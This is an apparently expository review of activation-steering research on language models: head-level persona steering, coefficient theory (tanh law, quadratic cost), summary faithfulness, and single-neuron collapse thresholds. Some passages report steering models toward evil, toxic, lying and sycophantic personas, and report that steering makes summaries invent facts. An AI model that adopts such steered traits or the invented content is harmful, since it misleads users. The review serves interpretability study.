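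To check that these heads produce personas, they set the outputs of the leading heads in Qwen to zero, first in layer 20 and then in two other layers. The persona faded even though the system prompt still specified it, while coherence and MMLU accuracy held steady. Zeroing random heads did not make the persona fade.

Izawa and colleagues then compared steering the three heads with steering at other points. They scored each method by the highest trait score it reached while coherence stayed above a floor, averaged over floors from 80 upwards. This is fairer than comparing methods at a single coefficient, because a weak intervention can't score well just by leaving the text intact.

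Steering only the three heads gave a humour score of 60.7 in Qwen, compared with 29.6 for steering the residual stream after the attention block and 17.8 for steering it after the MLP. Across the six personas, with amplification and suppression counted separately, steering the heads worked best in 11 of 12 cases in Qwen and 9 of 12 in Llama. The three exceptions in Llama were amplifying the three safety-related personas. For hallucination, steering the heads scored 38.5, compared with 56.3 for steering the residual stream after the attention block.

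The usable range can also be narrow. Amplifying the evil persona in Qwen scored only 14.3 and 22.3 at the two points in the residual stream, so steering could hardly make the model evil while keeping its text coherent. Bas and Novak's average of 71.3 for misaligned behaviours doesn't require the text to be coherent, which may be why these behaviours seem so easy to steer in their study.

Steering only selected heads widens the usable range of coefficients, but coherence still collapses when the coefficient is high enough. It is uncertain whether reduced noise explains the gain. Bas and Novak's result with larger sets of examples suggests that it does, but Louapre's Eiffel Tower vector came from an autoencoder, with no averaging over example texts, and it still wrecked the output. Steering a few heads may also help because three heads can change the residual stream in fewer ways than an arbitrary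 vector can.

The heads are harder to isolate in larger models. In Gemma 3 12B and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, Izawa and colleagues found influential heads spread over several layers. The remedy was less necessary for Gemma, though, because its coherence didn't drop even when steering pushed the trait score to its maximum.

### Summaries with invented facts

Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, tested steering on a practical task, summarising chats, news articles and scientific papers. They built difference-of-means vectors for topic, sentiment, toxicity and readability, each from at most 100 pairs of examples, and tested them on thirteen models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. Quality fell substantially in every model when the steering coefficient went above 2 or below −2, though it fell less in larger models.

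For readability steering, a judge model rated 250 summaries from 0 to 1 at each steering strength. Positive coefficients push towards simpler language.

| Coefficient | Simplicity | Fluency | Faithfulness to the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.02 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| −2 | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.68 |
| −1.5 | 0.14 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| −1 | 0.17 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| −0.5 | 0.41 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
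| 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| 1.5 | 0.94 | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.37 |

Simplicity peaks at a steering coefficient of 0.5, with almost no loss of fluency. Stronger steering lowers both. Fluency halves between coefficients of 1 and 2, and simplicity ends below its unsteered value.

Fluency fell at nearly the same rate whether steering was toward simple or complex prose, unlike coherence in the persona experiments. This fits Izawa and colleagues' explanation, since both kinds of prose are common in training text. Toxicity, which safety training discourages, behaved more like an extreme persona. In Llama 3.1 8B, summary quality dropped sharply once the toxicity coefficient exceeded 1, but was stable for sentiment coefficients between −1.5 and 1.5.

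Suppressing a trait can also ruin text. Braun and colleagues give an example from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, where a coefficient of −5 on the toxicity vector, which should make a summary less toxic, produced "and and thoughtful and and", followed by many more repetitions of "and". At a coefficient of +5, the same model repeated a single swear word.

Before the repetition sets in, the model starts to invent facts that fit the steering. One news article reported criticism of the airline Finnair over its statements about flying through Ukrainian airspace. Steered towards positive sentiment with a coefficient of 1.5, the small Llama model wrote that Finnair had won praise for reassuring its passengers. The sentence is fluent and relevant, so a check for repetition or a judge that looked only at style would miss the error.

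Braun and colleagues counted statements that contradicted the source in 25 summaries at each setting. The 1-billion-parameter model made 4 such errors without steering, 10 with sentiment steering at −1.5 and 9 at 1.5. The 8-billion-parameter model made 1 error without steering, 3 at −1.5 and 4 at 1.5. Readability steering led to fewer errors than sentiment steering in the smaller model, with 7 at −1.5 and 5 at 1.5. With so few summaries, any one difference could be chance, but the counts rose in both models and in both directions. Sentiment steering may cause more errors because changing a summary's sentiment often means changing what it reports, while wording can be simplified without changing the facts.

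### Combining steering with prompts

Prompting barely changed the quality of the summaries but often had a weaker effect than steering, especially in small models. In the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, a prompt for an optimistic summary raised average sentiment from −0.08 to 0.27, on a scale from −1 to 1. Steering reached 0.20 at a coefficient of 1 and 0.79 at 2. In larger models, prompting and steering were about equally effective.

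Combining prompting with steering gave the best trade-off. In Gemma 3 12B, a prompt and a steering coefficient of 0.5 in the matching direction shifted sentiment to about 0.5 or −0.5, while steering alone needed a coefficient of about 1.5 for a similar shift. In the readability test, fluency was 0.99 at a coefficient of 0.5 and 0.69 at 1.5, so lowering the coefficient by that much could prevent most of the damage. The benefit comes from being able to steer less, since at the same coefficient the combination damaged text more than steering alone did. It also didn't prevent collapse at very high coefficients.

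Whether steering is worth the trouble depends on how well prompting works by itself. *Mind the Coherence Gap* (2025) compares Goodfire's Auto Steer with prompting on ten goals in Llama models of 8 and 70 billion parameters. Prompting had roughly the best overall results, while Auto Steer alone lowered coherence by about 0.6 points and produced less of the target behaviour.

Braun and colleagues also tried steering only when necessary. At each token, they measured how far the activation lay along the line from the average activation without the trait to the average activation with it. If the activation was already past the average with the trait, they added nothing. This reduced the damage but also weakened the effect.

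Toxicity is the clearest case of a prompt making steering more effective. Steering alone rarely made the models toxic until the coefficient was high enough to make the summary incoherent. When Braun and colleagues also asked for toxic language in the prompt, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model produced it at moderate coefficients, while the text was still partly coherent.

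## A mathematical account of steering strength, tested on eleven models

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) derives the effect of the steering coefficient in a language model simple enough to solve exactly, then compares the results with eleven real models. In the simplified model, as the coefficient increases, most of the tokens that steering promotes first become more likely and then less likely, until only a few remain likely.

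### The simplified model

The vocabulary is divided into equal-sized, non-overlapping groups of tokens, and each group is a concept. In one of the paper's examples, the tokens are three lower-case letters, three capitals and three Greek letters. Every context (the text so far) contains tokens from only one concept, but the next token may come from another. A token has one fixed probability after any context from its own concept and a lower fixed probability after any other context. For instance, "e" is more likely after "languag" than after "LANGUAG".

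The language model stores one vector h for each context. A matrix W converts h into a score for every token, called a logit, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The model has no attention, MLP or normalisation. Training can set each h to any value, so researchers call this an unconstrained features model. Taimeskhanov and colleagues also assume perfect training, so that the model's probabilities equal the frequencies in its data.

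The steering vector v is the difference of means between some contexts with the target concept and an equal number without it.

### How steering changes each token's probability

The central quantity is a number M(z) for each token z:

M(z) = (average log-probability of z after the contexts with the concept) − (average log-probability of z after the contexts without it)

Taimeskhanov and colleagues call this the token's log-odds. It is positive for every token in the target concept and zero or negative for every other token.

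Suppose the target is lower-case letters, and each of the nine letters has probability 0.3 after letters of its own kind and 1/60 otherwise. The log-odds of a lower-case letter is then log(0.3 ÷ (1/60)) = log 18, or about 2.9. If the comparison texts, which lack the concept, are all capitals, a capital letter has log-odds of −2.9 and a Greek letter has 0. If half are capitals and half are Greek, both kinds have −1.4. The choice of comparison texts therefore affects which tokens the steering suppresses.

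With perfect training, each logit equals the log of the token's probability plus a constant, which softmax cancels out. Because W is linear, adding αv to h adds αM(z) to the logit of token z, apart from another such constant. Exponentiating gives

steered p(z) = p(z) × exp(αM(z)) ÷ (sum of the same product over all tokens)

Steering multiplies each token's probability by exp(αM(z)), then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. *Towards understanding steering strength* (Garreau, 2026), a talk on the same work, gives an equivalent formula that contains only differences between log-odds, so raising every token's M by the same amount would not change the probabilities.

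### Why most tokens rise and then fall

As α increases, the probability of token z changes at the rate

(current probability of z) × (M(z) − current average of M)

where the average weights each token by its steered probability. A token gains only while its log-odds is above this average. But steering keeps moving probability towards tokens with high log-odds, so the average itself climbs. It eventually overtakes every token except those with the highest M.

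For example, suppose a vector for joy acts on three tokens. "Ecstatic" has a base probability of 0.01 and log-odds of 2, "happy" has a base probability of 0.09 and log-odds of 1, and "the" has a base probability of 0.90 and log-odds of 0.

| α | "ecstatic" (M = 2) | "happy" (M = 1) | "the" (M = 0) | Average M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.74 | 0.32 |
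| 2 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 1.46 |
| 5 | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.004 | 1.94 |

The probability of "happy" rises until the average log-odds reaches 1, the log-odds of "happy", at α ≈ 2.25. It then falls as "ecstatic" becomes more likely. "The" starts below the average, and its probability only falls. At α = 2, the model could still plausibly write any of the three words. At α = 5, it would nearly always write "ecstatic", and if this happened in every context, the output would be that word repeated.

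Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that this pattern is general in the simplified model. The probability of every token whose log-odds lies strictly between the highest and the lowest has exactly one peak. The probability rises throughout for tokens with the highest log-odds and falls throughout for those with the lowest. Tokens outside the target concept always peak at a smaller α than tokens inside it. The peak may lie at a negative α, in which case positive steering only lowers the token's probability. Over some range of strengths, off-target tokens are therefore already losing probability while many target tokens are still gaining it. Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest that the best steering strengths lie in such a range, before the probability has collapsed onto a few tokens.

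The position of the peak depends on the prompt. If "ecstatic" started at 0.001 instead of 0.01, with the difference going to "the", "happy" would peak at about 3.4 instead of 2.25. This may partly explain why Louapre's Eiffel Tower feature needed different coefficients for different questions. Taimeskhanov and colleagues take it as a reason to adapt α to each prompt.

### The tanh law for a whole concept

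In the example, the combined probability of the two joyful words is 0.10 without steering, then 0.26, 0.57, 0.87 and finally 0.996. This S-shaped curve is the second result. If F(α) is the total probability of all the tokens in a concept, then

F(α) = ½ + ½ tanh((r + ν(α)) ÷ 2)

Here tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The constant r = log(F(0) ÷ (1 − F(0))) sets the starting point. The function ν(α) starts at zero and grows at a rate equal to the average M inside the concept minus the average M outside it. The paper gives the law for the average change per token, F(α) − F(0) divided by the number of tokens in the concept.

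One can write any probability between 0 and 1 in this form by choosing ν to fit, so the formula restricts the probability only through how ν behaves. For the target concept, the average M inside the concept always exceeds the average outside it, so the concept's probability keeps rising with α. The gap between the two averages can't exceed the difference between the highest and lowest log-odds, so ν grows at most in proportion to α, which limits how abruptly the probability can change.

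If every token in a concept has log-odds no higher than those of any token outside it, the concept's probability falls as α increases. If none of a concept's tokens has the highest or lowest log-odds, its probability goes to zero under strong steering in either direction. The theorem gives this limit of zero, although the paper's discussion describes such a concept as returning to its unsteered probability.

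In 2024, Park, Choe and Veitch predicted that the probability of other concepts would stay constant, but they made stronger assumptions, including that concept directions are at right angles to one another. Taimeskhanov and colleagues expect the prediction to hold for concepts nearly at right angles to the steering vector, but not for those whose representations overlap with the target's. The spillover from abortion to immigration in Anthropic's experiments could be due to such overlap.

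The target concept's probability never stops rising, which is compatible with the trait fading at high coefficients in the fifty-behaviour curves. F(α) counts tokens, while the judge in that study graded whole answers, so a string of joyful words can raise F(α) without being a joyful reply.

### The cost near zero

For small α, Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that steering raises cross-entropy, the logarithm of perplexity, by approximately

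½ × α² × (average over contexts of the variance of M)

The average weights each context by how often it occurs, and the variance is taken over next tokens sampled from the unsteered model. The term proportional to α is zero because a perfectly trained model already has the lowest possible cross-entropy, and a smooth curve is flat at its minimum.

Weak steering does little damage because the linear term is missing. Near zero, halving α cuts the damage to a quarter but reduces the gain in the target concept only by about half. The variance also explains why some vectors do more damage than others at the same α. A vector that favours some likely tokens over others does damage straight away, whereas one that mainly raises the probability of very unlikely tokens does little at first.

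The approximation soon fails as α grows. In the three-word example, the variance of M is 0.118, so the formula gives an increase of 0.059 at α = 1, while the exact increase is 0.088. At α = 5, the formula gives 1.5 and the exact value is 4.9. By then the exact value is rising almost linearly, by nearly 1.9 per unit of α, and in the simplified model it never levels off.

*Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) derives a matching formula without the artificial vocabulary. It compares steered and unsteered next-token probabilities using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For small steering vectors, this divergence is about half the variance of the changes in the logits. In the simplified model, those changes are αM(z), which gives the same formula as before. Raising every logit equally adds no divergence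 because it leaves the probabilities unchanged. This approximation is also local, and the true divergence can be larger or smaller.

In *A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space*, von Rütte, Anagnostidis and colleagues (2024) observed both patterns two years before the proofs. They steered Llama 2 and Mistral models towards concepts such as humour, creativity and truthfulness. To fit their noisy measurements, they assumed that the concept's probability follows tanh(α) and that the logarithm of perplexity rises with α². The theory supports the second assumption only near α = 0.

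Taimeskhanov and colleagues conclude that steering necessarily worsens overall performance, but their proof assumes a perfectly trained model. In a real model, slight steering in some direction could in principle lower the cross-entropy. The result also applies to average prediction over the whole training set, so it is compatible with the small MMLU gain that *CorrSteer* reports.

### What carries over to transformers

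Nearly all of these assumptions are false for real models. Concepts such as deceit don't correspond to fixed lists of words, one word can belong to several concepts, and ordinary prompts mix many of them. A token's probability depends on the whole context and takes far more than two values. Training is imperfect, and a vector added at a middle layer passes through many non-linear blocks before it reaches the output.

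The proofs about tokens and concepts rely mainly on target tokens having positive log-odds and all others having zero or negative log-odds, which looser assumptions about the data can also ensure. The quadratic cost requires only the simplified model and perfect training, not this separation. But the rise-and-fall theorem, the tanh law and the quadratic cost all omit the layers between the steering and the output, so for transformers they are predictions to test.

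For transformers, Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove only what happens as α becomes extremely large. After the last layer, the steered residual stream is

h + αv + R(α)

where h is the original activation at the steered layer and R(α) is everything that the later blocks add. Each of those blocks receives a normalised copy of the stream, whose length doesn't grow with α, so there is a ceiling on the size of its output. R(α) therefore stays within a fixed bound, while αv grows without limit.

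One more normalisation, written LN, then rescales the whole sum before the unembedding matrix W converts it into logits. As α grows, h and R(α) make up a vanishing share of the sum, and the logits approach

LN(v)Wᵀ for large positive α, and LN(−v)Wᵀ for large negative α

The prompt affects the output only through h and R(α), so in the limit the model gives the same next-token probabilities for every prompt.

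Normalisation also explains why the cross-entropy levels off. The simplified model has no normalisation, so its logits keep moving further apart as the steering strength grows, and the tokens with the highest log-odds end up with all the probability. In a transformer, the final normalisation makes the logits level off at finite values. Each token's probability then approaches a fixed value above zero, so the cross-entropy, which is an average of the negative logs of these probabilities, levels off too.

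Cross-entropy may settle at a very high level. Garreau plots its increase on vertical axes that extend to about 30 for GPT-2 and 40 for Gemma 3 1B. Guessing evenly among GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens would give a total cross-entropy of about 11. A model with a much higher total is confidently predicting the wrong tokens.

Rescaling the steered activation to its original length wouldn't prevent this, because a strong enough push still leaves it pointing along v. Von Rütte and colleagues rescaled activations this way, and their models still produced gibberish under strong steering.

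The proof covers the two extremes of the scale, but people steer at strengths between them. It doesn't show how large α has to be before the prompt stops mattering.

### Twelve concepts in eleven models

The eleven models ranged in size from a one-layer GPT with 9 million parameters to Qwen 3 8B. The others were three sizes of GPT-2, two smaller Qwen 3 models, two Gemma 3 models, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. The twelve concepts included character traits such as joy, evil, lying and sycophancy, and topics such as maths and medicine.

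For each concept, a larger model, Gemma 3 12B, wrote 500 texts in the first person as if it were the concept. The comparison texts were usually 500 passages that the model under test had written from an empty prompt, but in some runs they were about the opposite concept. Taimeskhanov and colleagues averaged the activations over all the tokens in each text, took the difference between the means of the two sets, and added the resulting vector at every position of the prompt. The main patterns also appeared with only ten texts in each set.

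#### Next-token probabilities

For a fixed prompt, the researchers tracked the probabilities of the eight tokens that were most likely at α = 200. As α increased, most of these probabilities rose and then fell, and a few rose throughout, as the theorem predicts. With steering at middle and late layers, many of the most likely tokens fitted the concept, such as "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter" for joy, or "terror" and "murderous" for evil. The match was looser for lying, where the tokens included both "absurd" and "truth". At early layers, the tokens were often unrelated to the concept.

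Choosing tokens by their probability at α = 200 leaves out any that had already become unlikely by then, so these plots can't show how much of the vocabulary follows the pattern.

The theory is also less successful at identifying which tokens take over. In the simplified model, they are the ones with the highest log-odds. Taimeskhanov and colleagues found that this held when they steered the final layer but generally not when they steered intermediate layers, presumably because later blocks change the vector's effect before it reaches the output. The rise and fall therefore appears in real models even where the simplified model predicts the wrong tokens.

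#### Concept probability

To measure how often a concept appeared, Taimeskhanov and colleagues sampled 32 completions for each of 12 prompts at every strength and had Gemma 3 12B judge whether each completion expressed the concept. They told the judge to accept a single related word, even in text that made no sense, so the test can detect the spread of concept words but can't find the point where the text becomes useless.

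The curves were mostly S-shaped. The appendix describes the prediction as "partially verified (more often true than false)". The curves were cleaner for joy than for lying, erratic at early layers, and less consistent for Llama 2 than for the other models.

Steering certain layers toward certain concepts made a hyphen or a full stop the most likely next token over a range of strengths, and the output degenerated before words related to the concept could dominate. This can't happen in the simplified model, where the target concept's total probability always rises with α. The experiments used lists of short sentences as the texts for each concept. These lists contain many full stops, so some of the vectors may have encoded punctuation along with the concept.

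In other cases, the error came from the judge. When the researchers steered Gemma 3 1B towards evil, the measured concept probability rose early, dipped and rose again. The early rise came from texts with words like "cold" and "sad", which the judge had counted as evil. A stricter prompt, with examples of what not to count, removed most of it. The choice of judge mattered less than the prompt if the judge could follow instructions. Three instruction-tuned judges gave similar curves, while a small base model gave unreliable ones.

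#### Cross-entropy

Taimeskhanov and colleagues measured cross-entropy on a million tokens of FineWeb, a large collection of web text. In all the models, cross-entropy followed the predicted U-shape around a steering strength of α = 0 and levelled off at large strengths in both directions. MMLU accuracy also fell as α for evil increased.

The agreement is good, but much of it is for very strong steering. The plots of next-token probabilities extend to α = 200 with vectors at their original length, whereas coherence in Bas and Novak's study was close to zero by a coefficient of 20. Coefficients from different studies aren't strictly comparable, but the text would probably be unusable over most of the range in these plots.

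### A separate test at low strengths

Bigelow and colleagues predicted an S-shaped response by a different route and tested it at much smaller coefficients. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, treat a model's behaviour as if it reflected a degree of belief in a concept, such as "I am answering as a narcissist". In their account, steering changes the prior belief and examples in the prompt act as evidence. The log-odds of the belief are

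a × (steering coefficient) + b + (a term that grows with the number of examples)

where a and b are constants fitted to the data. This is a straight line in the steering coefficient, so the probability of the behaviour follows an S-curve.

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with yes-or-no questions about five personas, using up to 128 examples in the prompt. For steering strengths left out of the fitting, the predicted and measured probabilities had a correlation of 0.98. The S-curve held for coefficients between −3 and 3 for psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism, but only between −1.5 and 1.5 for two personas related to nihilism. At larger coefficients the behaviour stopped rising steadily, and they restricted their main analysis to the range where it rose steadily.

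This test is better evidence for the S-curve at practical strengths than the plots that extend to 200. But the researchers read the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" directly from the model, so the test couldn't detect damage to longer text.

The formula also suggests why a prompt makes steering easier. Examples in the prompt and steering add to the same total, so a model needs less steering to adopt a persona when the prompt already contains evidence for it. Similarly, in Braun and colleagues' summaries, a matching instruction in the prompt reduced the coefficient needed for a given shift in sentiment.

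### A two-step rule for choosing the coefficient

Taimeskhanov and colleagues draw a procedure from their results:

1. Find α★, the largest coefficient before clear degeneration, and search only between 0 and α★. Signs of degeneration include probability piling up on a few tokens and output that hardly depends on the prompt.
2. Within that range, choose the coefficient that produces the most of the concept while staying within a quality budget, such as a maximum increase in cross-entropy.

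The first step is useful because both warning signs are visible in the next-token probabilities, so a researcher can compare them across a few unrelated prompts without generating or judging any text. But the rule doesn't give a value for α★, so researchers still have to search for it for each model and vector. Since the peaks move with the prompt, a value found on one set of prompts may be too high for another.

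In the second step, the budget determines most of the outcome. If the concept's probability always rises with α, as in the simplified model, the best coefficient is the largest the budget allows. In the three-word example, a cross-entropy budget of 0.1, or about 10% more perplexity, allows α ≈ 1.05 and raises the probability of the joyful words to 27%. A budget of 0.5 allows α ≈ 1.96 and raises it to 56%. The theory gives no reason to prefer either budget.

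Cross-entropy on web text is also a poor measure of some kinds of harm. An average over a million tokens of unrelated text could easily miss invented facts like the praise for Finnair, so a limit on acceptable harm for a summarising tool would also need to include factual errors.

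## Predicting collapse for single neurons

Taimeskhanov and colleagues recommend a procedure that starts with the largest coefficient before clear degeneration, which researchers have to find by trial and error. Liu (2026), in *Leverage Is Not Reach*, tries to calculate the point of collapse before any steering, for the simple case in which the steering vector comes from a single neuron.

### The dose and the budget

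An MLP block contains thousands of neurons. For each token, a neuron computes one number, multiplies its own fixed vector v by that number and adds the result to the block's output, which then joins the residual stream. Training fixes v, so a researcher can read it directly from the model's weights. Steering with the neuron adds extra units of v to the activation r:

r ← r + tv

This is the usual steering equation with t, which Liu calls the dose, in place of α. The same dose can be a strong push for one neuron and a weak one for another, so Liu measures it against a budget:

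B = |r| ÷ |v|

The bars stand for length. The budget B is the dose at which the push is as long as the activation, and the ratio g = t ÷ B is the relative strength of a dose t. If the activation has a length of 40 and v has a length of 0.5, B is 80, and a dose of 60 gives g = 0.75. Calculating B requires only the model's weights and one run on ordinary text.

### From the dose to an angle

Most neurons' vectors are nearly at right angles to the activation. The activation and the push then form the two short sides of a right triangle, and the steered activation is the hypotenuse, with length √(|r|² + t²|v|²). If θ is the angle between the steered activation and v, its cosine is the length of the push divided by the length of the hypotenuse. Dividing both by |r| gives

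cos θ = g ÷ √(1 + g²)

In the example, the short sides are 40 and 30 and the hypotenuse is 50, so cos θ is 30/50, or 0.6. Without steering, θ is 90° and its cosine is 0. As the dose increases, the activation turns towards v and the cosine approaches 1.

The push also lengthens the activation, here from 40 to 50, but normalisation removes the extra length from the next block's input, so only the rotation affects that block's computation. In Liu's theory, only the angle matters, although the stream itself stays longer. At very high doses, every activation points along v, so the output no longer depends on the prompt.

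Liu measured cos θ in six models and found it within about 0.02 of the formula at every dose. The rest of the formula is Pythagoras' theorem, so this match confirms that the starting angle is a right angle but isn't evidence about the models' behaviour. A few neurons that are already very active on ordinary text start at a smaller angle and need a corrected formula.

### The condition for coherent control

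Liu describes behaviour and collapse as two thresholds on cos θ. The trigger is the value at which the behaviour appears, and the ceiling is the value at which the text collapses. Steering can produce the behaviour in coherent text if

cos θ at the trigger < cos θ at the ceiling

As the dose increases, the activation must reach the angle that triggers the behaviour before it reaches the angle at which the text collapses.

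Liu calls this inequality the control-window law but acknowledges that it is close to a definition. Coherent control means that the behaviour appears while the text is still coherent, and the law restates this. The law makes a testable prediction only if researchers can estimate the thresholds before steering, because finding them by steering would already show whether the neuron works.

Liu estimates the ceiling by multiplying B by a number measured for each model family. There is no comparable method for the trigger, only a typical value for each kind of behaviour. Liu tried to predict the trigger from the model's response to doses too small to change the behaviour, but this response averaged 0.16 for neurons known to work and 0.13 for random neurons in the same layers. An estimate based on the probabilities of the first token came close for a language switch but gave no reachable trigger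 for an arithmetic switch that works in practice.

### Switching language and arithmetic

The language switch is a neuron in Qwen3-4B. At a suitable dose, the model answers "What is a computer?" in Chinese, and it did the same for all 12 English test prompts. It switched even when the prompt told it to answer only in English. The arithmetic switch, which Liu found in two models, turns addition into multiplication, so "3 + 4 =" leads to "3 × 4 = 12". A program can check the answer exactly, without a judge model.

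| Switch | Model | Trigger: cos θ | Trigger: g | Ceiling: cos θ | Ceiling: g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Chinese | Qwen3-4B | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.84 | 1.55 |
| Addition to multiplication | Qwen3.5-2B | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.84 | 1.55 |
| Addition to multiplication | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.3–0.4 | 0.31–0.44 | 0.84 | 1.55 |

Inverting the formula for a trigger of 0.3 gives g = 0.3 ÷ √(1 − 0.09), or about 0.31. On average, Qwen and Llama models collapse at values of g between 1.37 and 1.65, so the dose can rise to between four and five times its value at the trigger before the text collapses. Gemma-3 collapses at about 0.31, so a switch with the same trigger would take effect just as the model collapsed.

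Other behaviours have higher triggers. Refusal reaches half its full effect near cos θ = 0.45, or g ≈ 0.5. Steering another neuron in Qwen3.5-2B produces claims that simple sums are "mathematically impossible". The trigger for this behaviour is near cos θ = 0.6, or g ≈ 0.75.

The trigger also depends on how much text the researcher reads. At cos θ = 0.20, the language switch appeared only after 96 tokens, but at 0.28 it appeared on the first token. The arithmetic switch took eight tokens to appear, and a larger dose didn't make it appear sooner. The breakdown at the upper end is also gradual. In Llama, the arithmetic output starts to break down at about cos θ = 0.75 (g = 1.13), well before the ceiling in the table. Near the ceiling, the language neuron still produces Chinese, but the text is repetitive, so a detector that only checks for Chinese characters would record a success.

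To check whether the choice of neuron matters, Liu steered with ten random neurons for each switch, drawn from the same layer and with similar budgets. None of the 20 produced the switch. Their outputs were usually ordinary English or correct addition, which shows that turning the activation by the right amount isn't enough if the direction is wrong.

Even with a suitable direction, switching languages works in few models. *Perturbation Probing* (Liu, 2026) added a direction to the residual stream and switched English to Chinese on 99.1% of 580 prompts in three models, but the method failed in the other sixteen.

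### Where random neurons ruin the text

Liu tested whether B predicts collapse by steering with 24 random neurons in each of six models, and later added two models. Text counted as collapsed when fewer than 30% of its pairs of neighbouring words were distinct.

| Model | Average g at collapse | Equivalent cos θ | Share of variation in the collapse dose explained by B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 1.37 | 0.81 | 76% |
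| Qwen3.5-2B | 1.43 | 0.82 | 48% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1.65 | 0.86 | 71% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.62 | 0.85 | 50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.46 | 0.83 | 40% |
| Mistral 7B | 1.79 | 0.87 | 74% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 1.38 | 0.81 | 25% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.31 | 0.30 | 97% |

The averages for seven of the eight models are close together, but individual neurons vary much more. In Llama, the standard deviation is 29% of the average, so a typical neuron collapses the text between g = 1.0 and g = 1.9. Pooling the first six models made the budget seem to explain 98% of the variation. Liu discarded that figure because it came mostly from Gemma-3, whose budgets are far larger than the other models'.

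Steering along randomly chosen neurons ruins the text at roughly similar relative strengths, even though the neurons have no meaning in common. This suggests that the limit in Anthropic's experiments came from the layer rather than the features. The strength still varies between neurons, so direction also matters.

Vectors with a strong meaning may cause collapse sooner. Louapre's Eiffel Tower vector ruined the text beyond a relative strength of about two thirds, less than half of Liu's average for the same Llama model. Liu's lenient test explains only part of this gap, because Louapre's strings of capital E's would fail that test too. The ceiling for random neurons is therefore probably too high for a vector that later layers respond to strongly.

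Damage also tracks relative strength for other kinds of steering vector. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) used difference-of-means vectors to steer Llama, Mistral and Qwen models towards seven behaviours. The increase in prediction error on Wikipedia text had a rank correlation of 0.82 with relative strength. The change in behaviour depended on the vector's direction, as with Liu's switches. The steering vectors raised the average probability of the intended answer by 0.124, compared with 0.001 for random vectors of the same length.

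Measuring steering strength as a fraction of the activation's length doesn't make models fully comparable. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, steered 17 models towards concepts such as Paris using this measure. The effect rose and then fell as strength increased, as in the fifty-behaviour study, but the best strength differed between models.

### Predictions for fifteen neurons

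In a second test, Liu recorded predictions for fifteen neurons in five models before steering with them. All fifteen affect refusal, so the test didn't include the language and arithmetic switches, which have lower triggers.

The predicted ceilings differed from the measured ones by an average of 0.14 (95% confidence interval 0.09 to 0.23). For neurons in the first four fifths of the layers, the average error was about 0.07. These errors look smaller than they are because cos θ changes very slowly at high doses. If the predicted ceiling is 0.82, an error of 0.14 in either direction allows any value from g = 0.93 to g = 3.4.

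The predictions for individual neurons were also no more accurate than family averages. Guessing 0.83 for every Qwen and Llama neuron and 0.30 for both Gemma-3 neurons would have given the same average error of 0.14. That average covers fourteen neurons, because one had no predicted ceiling. The useful parts of the prediction are converting doses into relative strengths and knowing that Gemma-3 differs from Qwen and Llama.

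Liu also predicted whether each of fifteen neurons had a usable range, and was right about eleven. Ten of the neurons had one, so predicting "yes" every time would have been right for ten. Liu acknowledges that this improvement is marginal and treats the ceiling error as the main result. The improvement comes entirely from Gemma-3, where Liu correctly predicted that neither neuron had a usable range. For the thirteen neurons in the Qwen and Llama models, Liu was right about nine, one fewer than if the prediction had always been "yes".

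The trigger estimates are a weakness. Liu assumed a trigger of 0.45 for nearly every neuron, but the measured values ranged from 0.22 to 0.70.

One neuron seemed to break the rule because it gave coherent control even though its trigger, 0.67, was above its ceiling, 0.57. Liu measured it again and found that the low ceiling came from doses of the opposite sign to those that produced the behaviour. With both thresholds measured on the same sign, the trigger was about 0.40 and the ceiling at least 0.85. The correction is reasonable, but Liu made it after seeing the result. The rule is also hard to refute, because a neuron that never produces the behaviour counts as having no reachable trigger and so can't contradict it.

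Together, the two tests are fairly good evidence that, within a model family, relative strength roughly predicts where text collapses. They give little reason to think anyone can tell in advance which neurons will steer a model successfully.

### Three ways the range can be empty

The text may collapse before the behaviour appears. Liu predicted this for the two Gemma-3 neurons, estimating ceilings of about 0.3, and measured ceilings of 0.22 and 0.09. Even the language and arithmetic switches in the other models need a cosine of about 0.3.

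A neuron may also be too close to the end of the model for steering to work. Two Qwen neurons about 90% of the way through the layers never produced the behaviour at any dose that left the text coherent, although Liu had predicted a usable range for both. Liu attributes this to too few layers remaining for the intervention to change the behaviour.

The third obstacle is an extra normalisation step in Gemma-3, which rescales the MLP block's output before it joins the residual stream. In most models, a neuron's contribution to the stream grows without limit as the neuron is forced to higher values. In Gemma-3, the neuron can dominate the block's output, but the normalisation limits the length of that output. Liu forced four neurons to values as high as 80 and as low as −80, and cos θ never exceeded 0.19. The text stayed coherent because the push was weak.

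This cap applies only to changing the neuron's own value. Adding v directly to the residual stream bypasses the normalisation and can bring cos θ to about 0.9, but the text collapses long before that. Most researchers add their steering vectors directly to the stream, where only the first two obstacles matter.

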